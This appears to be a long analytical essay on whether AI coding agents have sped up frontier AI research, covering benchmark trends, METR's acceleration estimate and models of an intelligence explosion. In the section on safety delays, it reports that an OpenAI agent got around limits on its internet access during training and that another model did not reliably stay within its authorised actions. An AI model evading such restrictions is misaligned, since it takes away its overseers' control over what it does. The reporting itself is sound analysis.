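Experiments also compete for chips with paying customers. In 2024 OpenAI spent an estimated $1.8 billion on inference, a little over a quarter of its compute spending. OpenAI has since described a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for its models grows faster than capacity. A successful product can therefore take chips from research in the short run, although its revenue can pay for more chips later. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol independently made several improvements that help the company serve customers with the same hardware, so agents can also free some chips.

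The agents need chips too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the share of OpenAI's compute used for inference for its own coding work grew 100-fold in six months. The number of tokens from agents grew about 22-fold.

A 100-fold rise in the share can still leave most of the compute for experiments. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100% now. It would have reached only 1% if it started at 0.01%, or 10% if it started at 0.1%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company with automated research will use 5% to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

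At customer prices, a day of agent use by OpenAI's median researcher costs at least as much as one of Hugging Face's small SmolLM3 comparisons. For the heaviest tenth of users, it costs as much as at least 12. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, because customer prices normally include a profit. An agent could easily be worth this much if it prevents one failed test on a large model, but not if it writes code for experiments that nobody has the chips to run.

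Doubling the number of agents takes more computing power from experiments when many agents are already running. Suppose a company divides all its research chips between agents and experiments. Doubling the agents' share from 5% to 10% gives it twice as much AI labour and reduces its experimental compute by only about 5%. Doubling their share from 30% to 60% reduces experimental compute by 43%, and agents would then be using up the chips they need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference, so outsiders can't tell how close any company is to that point.

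## Have frontier models been improving faster since coding agents arrived?

Frontier models began to improve faster in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and the pace then held roughly steady until September 2026. Anthropic's models have been improving even faster since October 2025, and METR credits AI with most of that speedup. The two findings are based on different models and tests.

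### Comparing models that took different tests

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them, so no single test covers both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one score, with a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows from item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory's basic formula is:

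expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit more capable should score 73%. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known results. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models took both.

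The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so 14 points is 70% of the gap between those two models. Nobody knows whether equal steps on this scale take equal amounts of research or are equally useful. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

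METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built the first version from three sets of tasks. The shortest took a software developer one to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result applies to tasks like those in the test, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any job a person finishes in 12 hours.

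### A speed-up that came too early

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 1, 2026, separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from non-reasoning models. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by six points a year.

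Coding agents cannot have caused this change, because Claude Code came out only in February 2025 and developers adopted agents widely later that year.

If agents made a large difference once they became good, scores should have started rising faster a second time. Karpathy dates the turning point for agents to December 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. In Epoch AI's table, the top score rose by 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning model to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by 15.0 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the pace had doubled in December, the best model in June would have scored about 170, but Fable 5 scored 162.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, well inside the range of 162 to 171 projected from the existing trend for its release date.

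This comparison can rule out a sudden doubling in the pace of progress across the industry, but not a modest speedup. Progress that was 20% faster would have added only about 1.5 points in those six months, which is less than the uncertainty in Fable 5's score, whose 90% interval is 159.3 to 165.8.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the earlier speed-up also appears in other measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to part of each of four sets of results, then tested how well they predicted the rest. Progress had clearly sped up in three of the four (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index). The best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so it is unclear whether progress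 had moved to a new steady pace or was still accelerating.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved any faster than before.

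### Why the time horizon stopped helping

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Its revised tests of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, equivalent to 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Epoch AI dates the change in trend to October 2024, with progress 40% faster afterwards. This timing again suggests that the speedup came from reasoning models rather than agents.

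The time horizon can't reliably show whether progress sped up further in 2026, because the test has too few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by spring. When a model completes almost every task, its score depends on a handful of the longest ones. If only four tasks were longer than 16 hours, for example, solving one more would raise a model's success rate on them by 25 percentage points.

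Companies publish examples of much longer work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and that it directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface. Individual successes like this cannot replace the time horizon, which is based on a success rate and so also counts failed attempts.

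### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe it had reached that threshold. In September, it again found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, according to the system card (technical document) for Claude Opus 5.5. But that same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that progress had become "drastically faster" because AI was building AI.

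The two statements are compatible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x. At 1.5x, a year's progress takes eight months, which is a drastic change for an AI company but less than a doubling. The threshold also requires the change to last and to come from AI. Anthropic can establish that only after releasing several models and ruling out other causes, whereas Amodei could draw on what he saw in unreleased models and in daily work. Each statement also had a purpose. Amodei was arguing for the industry to slow down, and declaring the threshold crossed would have obliged Anthropic to have its security measures ready.

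In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine its claim about the threshold.

In the resulting report, published on November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The estimate relies partly on three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying pace. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to believe. They also raised the estimate from the 1.7x that Anthropic had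 given in a system card for one of its Haiku models.

METR looked for explanations other than AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez reports that none of these could explain why it lasted. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. AI contributed mostly by helping researchers. CNA adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

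If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). That is slightly below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling and not far from September's "at least 1.5x". But 1.9x is an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the current figure could be higher. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's overall judgement is that progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, a wider range than the statistical interval around 1.9x. That judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

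The result is somewhat more credible because it surprised the people who produced it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Anthropic's redactions still prevent outsiders from checking much of it.

### One company and the whole frontier

The ECI shows a straight line even though Anthropic appears to have nearly doubled its pace, partly because the line follows whichever company has the best model at the time. A company that starts behind can speed up a great deal before it affects the frontier.

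Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models provide a rough check. The scores rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, which is almost exactly METR's baseline period. The pace since then depends heavily on which model is used as the endpoint.

| Last model in the comparison | Gain since Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Points a year | Compared with the earlier pace |
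|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 10.8 points | 16.4 | 1.3x |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 15.6 points | 22.4 | 1.7x |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 14.7 points | 18.0 | 1.4x |

So Anthropic's models improved faster on a public index too, though the speedup was less than 1.9x and much of the gain came from one model. Some of the gain was also from catching up with competitors, since Sonnet 4.5 scored about three points below the best model at the time and Fable 5 scored about one point above its nearest rival. A company that is behind can often catch up by adopting methods that others have shown to work, but this gets harder once it is in the lead.

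The indexes also differ. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method, but with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. In *Epoch AI*, hugobowne writes that too few results link Anthropic's internal tests to the public ones for the two sets of scores to be directly comparable. A company's private tests may track the abilities it is trying hardest to improve. They may also detect gains that public benchmarks miss because the best models already score close to the maximum on them.

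Earlier in the year, the same disagreement was about a single model, Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported outside estimates that placed Mythos on Epoch AI's existing trend. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. His conclusion was reasonable in spring 2026, but METR's report is now the main evidence against it.

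### Steady progress from growing effort

Coding agents could have helped even if models have kept improving at a steady rate. AI companies have increased their research spending every year, and progress might have slowed without those increases.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that the pace of research rises with compute to the power of 0.45, so tripling compute each year would multiply the pace by about 1.6 annually, even if nobody worked any faster. The rate at which frontier models improve did not increase by nearly that much from one year to the next.

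One explanation is that improvements are getting harder to find. Suppose each year's gain of 14 points takes 1.6 times as much research as the last. A company that triples its compute every year then does just enough research to keep its pace. If each gain instead takes twice as much research as the last, the company also needs to get about 1.25 times as much research from the same chips, which agents could make possible. The same straight line would therefore mean that agents added nothing in the first case and that they prevented a slowdown in the second.

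Training compute that grows fourfold every year can support steady progress, but progress should speed up only if compute starts growing faster or something else changes. METR saw no sign that training compute had started growing faster. It also found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would hold back progress over the next 12 months, although its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

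Three other changes happened at about the same time as coding agents spread. Companies hired more researchers, which raises output with or without AI. Competition gave them reason to release models sooner, which can produce a one-time jump in the models available without making research faster. If a company cuts the delay between finishing and releasing a model from four months to two, outsiders see its progress two months earlier, but the time between later releases doesn't shrink. Companies also learned how to train reasoning models, and may still have been benefiting from that discovery in 2026.

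The ECI also doesn't measure cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of only 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but at less than a third of the cost. On a test of scientific work, the new model scored nine percentage points higher, also at less than a third of the cost. If OpenAI's own comparisons hold up, much of the progress between September and November was in making models cheaper to run.

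### Sceptics and the AI 2027 timetable

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam uses results like these to argue that the expected acceleration has not appeared. His evidence includes a chart of OpenAI's models on real research tasks, and he reads it as showing flat performance. The chart usefully complements benchmark scores because these tasks are closer to the work that would have to speed up.

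But the success rate may stay flat even as agents do more, if researchers give them harder tasks as they improve. OpenAI's records of its staff's agent use, which sort tasks by length, show that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. A company's research could also speed up without agents scoring better on a fixed set of difficult tasks, if they took over enough of the easier ones. Naam's case was stronger before METR published its report, which drew on unreleased models that he could not have included.

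Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion and places a twofold speed-up several months ahead of the AI 2027 timetable. The comparison is loose because the AI 2027 multipliers leave out growth in training compute, whereas METR measured how quickly models' test scores rose while compute kept growing. METR's estimate also applies to only one company. To stay on the scenario's schedule, a leading developer would need a superhuman coder and a fivefold speed-up by March 2027, four months after METR reported a speed-up of about two.

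### Models that wait for safety work

Faster research brings the next model to the public sooner only if the developer is willing to release it. In 2026, safety and security problems delayed several of OpenAI's plans, partly because its agents had broken out of their restrictions.

Pauses in training followed the compute cuts of July and August. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The pause on tool use affects research most directly, because a coding agent is a model that uses tools.

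On September 28 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Faster coding would not have removed this obstacle, since OpenAI already had the model.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "high" level in the company's AI self-improvement category, which covers the ability to speed up AI development. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Such preparation may take up more of the time before a release as models get better at AI research.

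Release delays also distort the public record, because the ECI dates models by their release. If every release is delayed by three months, the trend line moves three months later and its slope stays the same. If the delays get longer, progress looks slower than it is. Suppose a company doubles its pace from 14 to 28 points a year, but its release delay grows from zero to six months over that year. The public sees a 28-point gain over 18 months, or about 19 points a year, so the pace appears to have risen by only a third.

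A late release delays a company's own research less than it might seem to, provided that staff can use the model while customers wait. Anthropic's staff reported their largest productivity gains with a model that was only available internally. OpenAI's September pause was different because it limited what the company's own researchers could do with their best models. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. If developers do hold back on purpose, release dates will become an even worse guide to how fast AI could improve.

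## Could the speed-up feed on itself and become an intelligence explosion?

A company that has become faster will not necessarily keep getting faster. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 could reflect a single jump to a new pace or the start of a longer acceleration. A calibration from September 2026 suggests that the loop from better AI to faster research was still too weak to sustain itself, but the calibration's inputs are so uncertain that reasonable changes to them reverse the result.

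### A jump and a loop

Suppose a company takes 12 months to make each of a series of equally large steps of progress, and coding agents then double its pace. If nothing else changes, every later step takes six months, so the speed-up happens only once.

In a loop, each step also gives the company a better model to do research with. If this makes each step a tenth shorter than the last, the steps take 6, 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4 months. They keep getting shorter even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips.

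But if ideas get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them, the steps get longer despite the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation and add AI to it. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips. That model makes researchers more productive or does some of their work, and the added research effort produces better algorithms. But each improvement usually takes more effort than the last. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

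Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

| Term | What it measures | Value in the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | How many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles | 1 |
| Research effort's response to capability | The proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point | Unknown, here called x |
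| Capability's response to efficiency | The ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 | 6.5 |

The return to research is 1 because pretraining efficiency, research staff and computing power each roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. This assumption may be wrong if many methods work better at large scale.

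With these values, 1 × x × 6.5 exceeds 1 when x is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

When efficiency doubles, the next model gains 4.5 points. If x is 0.15, those points double the research effort. With a return to research of 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, so it takes as long as the last one. An x of 0.15 is therefore the break-even point, and successive doublings get faster if x is higher and slower if it is lower.

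### Is the loop strong enough now?

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start and take the 4x uplift at the end from Anthropic's staff poll. The response per point is then ln(4)/16, or about 0.09, since 16 successive increases of about 9% multiply to a fourfold increase.

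This is below the threshold of 0.15. Each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by a factor of only about 1.5, but the next doubling would need twice as much research. If twice the effort halves the time, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

Only the first row of the table is Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation. The other rows are illustrations that each change one assumption to show how it affects the answer.

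| Assumption | Response per ECI point | Threshold | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x uplift over 16 points | 0.09 | 0.15 | No |
| 2x uplift over 16 points | 0.04 | 0.15 | No |
| Return to research of 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.31 | No |
| 4x faster labour raises research effort only 2.1x | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| The whole 4x came in the last 8 points | 0.17 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, not 3x | 0.09 | 0.07 | Yes |

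The 2.1x comes from Greenblatt's rule of thumb with compute held fixed. This matters because the condition requires a rise in total research effort, of which people's labour is only part. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point, so their 0.09 is probably too high for the period as a whole.

The response may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. Early coding tools helped little, so most of the uplift probably came from the later models. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But if the whole 4x came in the last eight points and Greenblatt's rule is right, the response is about 0.10, again below the threshold.

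The last row uses Anson Ho's best guess for how much algorithmic efficiency grows each year across all of training. The 3x in the main calculation covers only pretraining and comes from a study published in 2024. Ho's estimate is very uncertain, so the threshold based on it is too.

The 4x uplift is also self-reported and is for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, because companies use far more inference compute for their own work. If algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen and the threshold is higher.

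Another way to estimate x is from research spending. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research output rises with 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues combine this rule with 2023 estimates of how well a more capable model can replace extra copies of a weaker one. In their formula, x equals 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. A company would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, and the 2023 estimates predate today's agents.

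Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. They also say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How a loop can start and then stop

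Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. AI may improve one part of training quickly and barely help with another. Cunningham and colleagues describe this case with a formula:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the efficiency of the whole process, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its two parts. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each part, and AI improves only the second part. Doubling the second part's efficiency cuts the total to 75 units, and doubling it again cuts the total to 62.5. As in Amdahl's law, the total can never fall below the 50 units that the first part needs.

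The feedback weakens for the same reason. The second part's share of the total falls from 50% to 33% and then to 20%, so further gains there do less for the next model. Suppose the loop would have a strength of 3 (the product in the condition) if AI improved both parts equally. With AI improving only the second part, the strength is 1.5 at the start, 1 after that part's efficiency has doubled and 0.6 after another doubling. The second part's improvement speeds up at first and then slows down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

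A spurt also ends when the part being improved reaches its limit, as chip utilisation eventually must. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude, so a feedback loop that improves them could last much longer. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making inference more efficient, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

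To outside observers, a temporary speed-up may look just like the start of an intelligence explosion. A few years of test scores would show that progress had accelerated, but not whether AI would soon run out of improvements it could make. It would help to know which parts of training AI was improving and how much further each could be improved.

Agents could also strengthen the loop by finding ways to run models with less computing power. The same chips could then run more agents to look for better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues show that the effects of better training methods and more efficient inference add up, so together they could make progress self-sustaining when better training methods alone would not. They think this extra loop is currently weak, since the agents in METR's NanoGPT test soon stopped gaining much from extra spending.

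### Faster progress in a narrow field

AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the loop to continue.

For example, a company might train a model that is very good at lowering the loss of other models and writing fast kernels. Its successors might be even better at both, but hardly better at running a hospital department or negotiating a difficult contract. Those skills may depend on data that the company lacks and better algorithms would not supply.

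Narrow progress would probably still extend to other work that is easy to check. Besides mathematics and programming, Cunningham and colleagues mention games and computational chemistry. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could settle old mathematical problems and help chemists find new materials, while progress stayed slow in work that is harder to check.

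This limits what METR's 1.9x estimate can show, because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Economic data also give some reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. This is weak evidence about what the models can do, however, because firms may take years to adopt a useful tool.

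A narrow speed-up could later broaden. An AI searching for ways to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Models could then learn skills that have little training data. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is.

### Loops through money and chips

So far, the model has held the supply of chips fixed. In practice, better AI models bring in money, and companies spend much of it on computing power. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can improve the software used to build AI, help design better chips, or help produce more chips.

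Software gains can spread quickly because a company can run new code on chips it already has. Better chips need a factory, and more chips need buildings and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect economic loops to be slower, but the effects of these loops add to those of better algorithms. In their model, a software loop of strength 0.6 and an economic loop of strength 0.5 would together pass the threshold.

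Two rough trends suggest that the economic loop could be strong. In the calibration, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 ECI points. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If ten times the revenue paid for ten times the compute, this loop would have a strength of about 1 even without better algorithms.

That calculation is only an illustration and probably makes the loop look stronger than it is. Revenue also grows when a company gives more of its chips to customers or raises its profit margin. AI companies have paid for much of their growth with investors' money, so current revenue does not directly determine how many chips they can buy. Tenfold growth also cannot continue for long. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would reach $50 trillion after three tenfold increases, a large part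 of the world's yearly output.

Political opposition can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more compute, cancellations like these would slow it however productive the agents were.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

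In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine that AI can already do all the work of AI research but gets no extra chips. They conclude that better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster.

They illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know how to run the AI on half as many chips, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling in efficiency takes three papers, the two copies finish them in 1.5 months. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and so on. Their total never exceeds eight months, so under the formula, efficiency becomes infinite within that time. Real progress would slow as it approached physical limits.

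Eth and Davidson summarise the balance with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 60, 120, 240 |
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
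| 2 | 30, 21, 15, 11 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5 |

This r corresponds to the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. The other two terms in that condition multiply to 1 in Eth and Davidson's scenario, because AI does all the research and making software twice as good doubles the AI labour. In the September 2026 calibration, they multiply to only about 0.56. The two analyses are compatible because the loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but become self-sustaining after full automation, provided that r was above 1.

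To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how quickly software improved in several fields with how quickly research effort grew. Their central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way to find the best use of limited resources) and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. A rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4, but they advise readers to treat that figure with great caution.

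These figures leave out some gains, such as new abilities and better ways to use a finished model. Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 when they include those gains. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for their experiments each year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and about 30% less time if r is 2.

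The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the speed-up would become an intelligence explosion. The adjustments for missing gains and fixed hardware rest largely on judgement, and they affect the answer as much as the data do.

Long training runs are another obstacle. If every generation needs a run of several months, AI researchers cannot produce a new one every week. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

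Such delays could still matter. When the AI Futures Project changed its model in 2026 to include the training needed to apply software improvements, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the model. A company that needs most of its efficiency gains to make better models will also have less left to shorten its training runs.

Eth and Davidson think a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" after full automation, unless people prevent it. Even without an explosion, progress could be fast for a while. If r were 0.7 and software first doubled in a month, it would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing further. They suggest that companies set a limit, such as five times the recent pace of software progress, and agree not to pass it without strong security and outside oversight. Rules based only on the number of chips would not cover this kind of progress.

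### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help to improve themselves, but he expects much of the gain to be lost. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he says an explosion requires that models keep producing better models in a closed loop, that each generation bring a larger improvement than the last, and that the process not lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction will undermine all three.

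One source of friction is the agents' narrow focus, which Lambert had already criticised in 2025. People may not find a model with a lower loss more useful, and the best researchers combine many methods without letting one spoil another. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searched for better network designs and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed how he worked.

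Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot by running three or four agents at once, and some people can use 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so the hundredth agent may repeat what the tenth has tried.

But people do not have to write every task themselves. Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build an operating system suggests that a model can divide up a large project. However, Anthropic makes the model, and building an operating system is a much clearer goal than finding a better way to train AI. The example weakens Lambert's point about handing out tasks more than his point about repeated ideas.

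Lambert still expects people to control the largest compute budgets, because research leaders have to choose between competing projects. He thinks this alone would slow progress only slightly, but he sees it as a reason to doubt that AI will soon run the whole process.

Lambert expects agents to automate much of the engineering and then the basic research, such as choosing settings and testing small changes to a model's design. After that, he sees no simple next step. Better infrastructure allows more experiments, but may not produce a new approach as important as reasoning models were. A reader commenting on the essay objects that models will create large amounts of useful synthetic data, especially in mathematics, and that this will outweigh the growing complexity. That objection fits the recent gains in fields where results are easy to check, but does less to address Lambert's doubts about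 other fields.

Friction alone does not rule out acceleration. A loop with a strength of 1.8 before losses could lose 40% of that and still be at 1.08. Lambert gives no figures for the losses, so his argument supports a lower estimate of the loop's strength but does not show that it must stay below 1.

Whether progress fits Lambert's prediction of "more linear than exponential" depends on the scale used to measure it. The steady ECI trend up to September 2026 fits his forecast, but a straight-line rise of about 15 ECI points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute every year. The trend therefore already describes exponential growth in the combined effect of compute and algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, self-sustaining acceleration would make the ECI line bend upwards even if staff and chips stopped growing.

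### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of acceleration are hard to compare because they describe different events. The most precise definition comes from a pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions, about growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. If a new model uses twice the compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold.

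Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that post-training improvements were the part most likely to speed up.

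METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only from 20% to 20.5%. Experts thought acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The study was small, its experts were not a representative sample, and it took place in August 2025, before most of the progress in coding agents. Even a threefold acceleration would not necessarily be self-sustaining.

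Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting full automation, which does not guarantee acceleration.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

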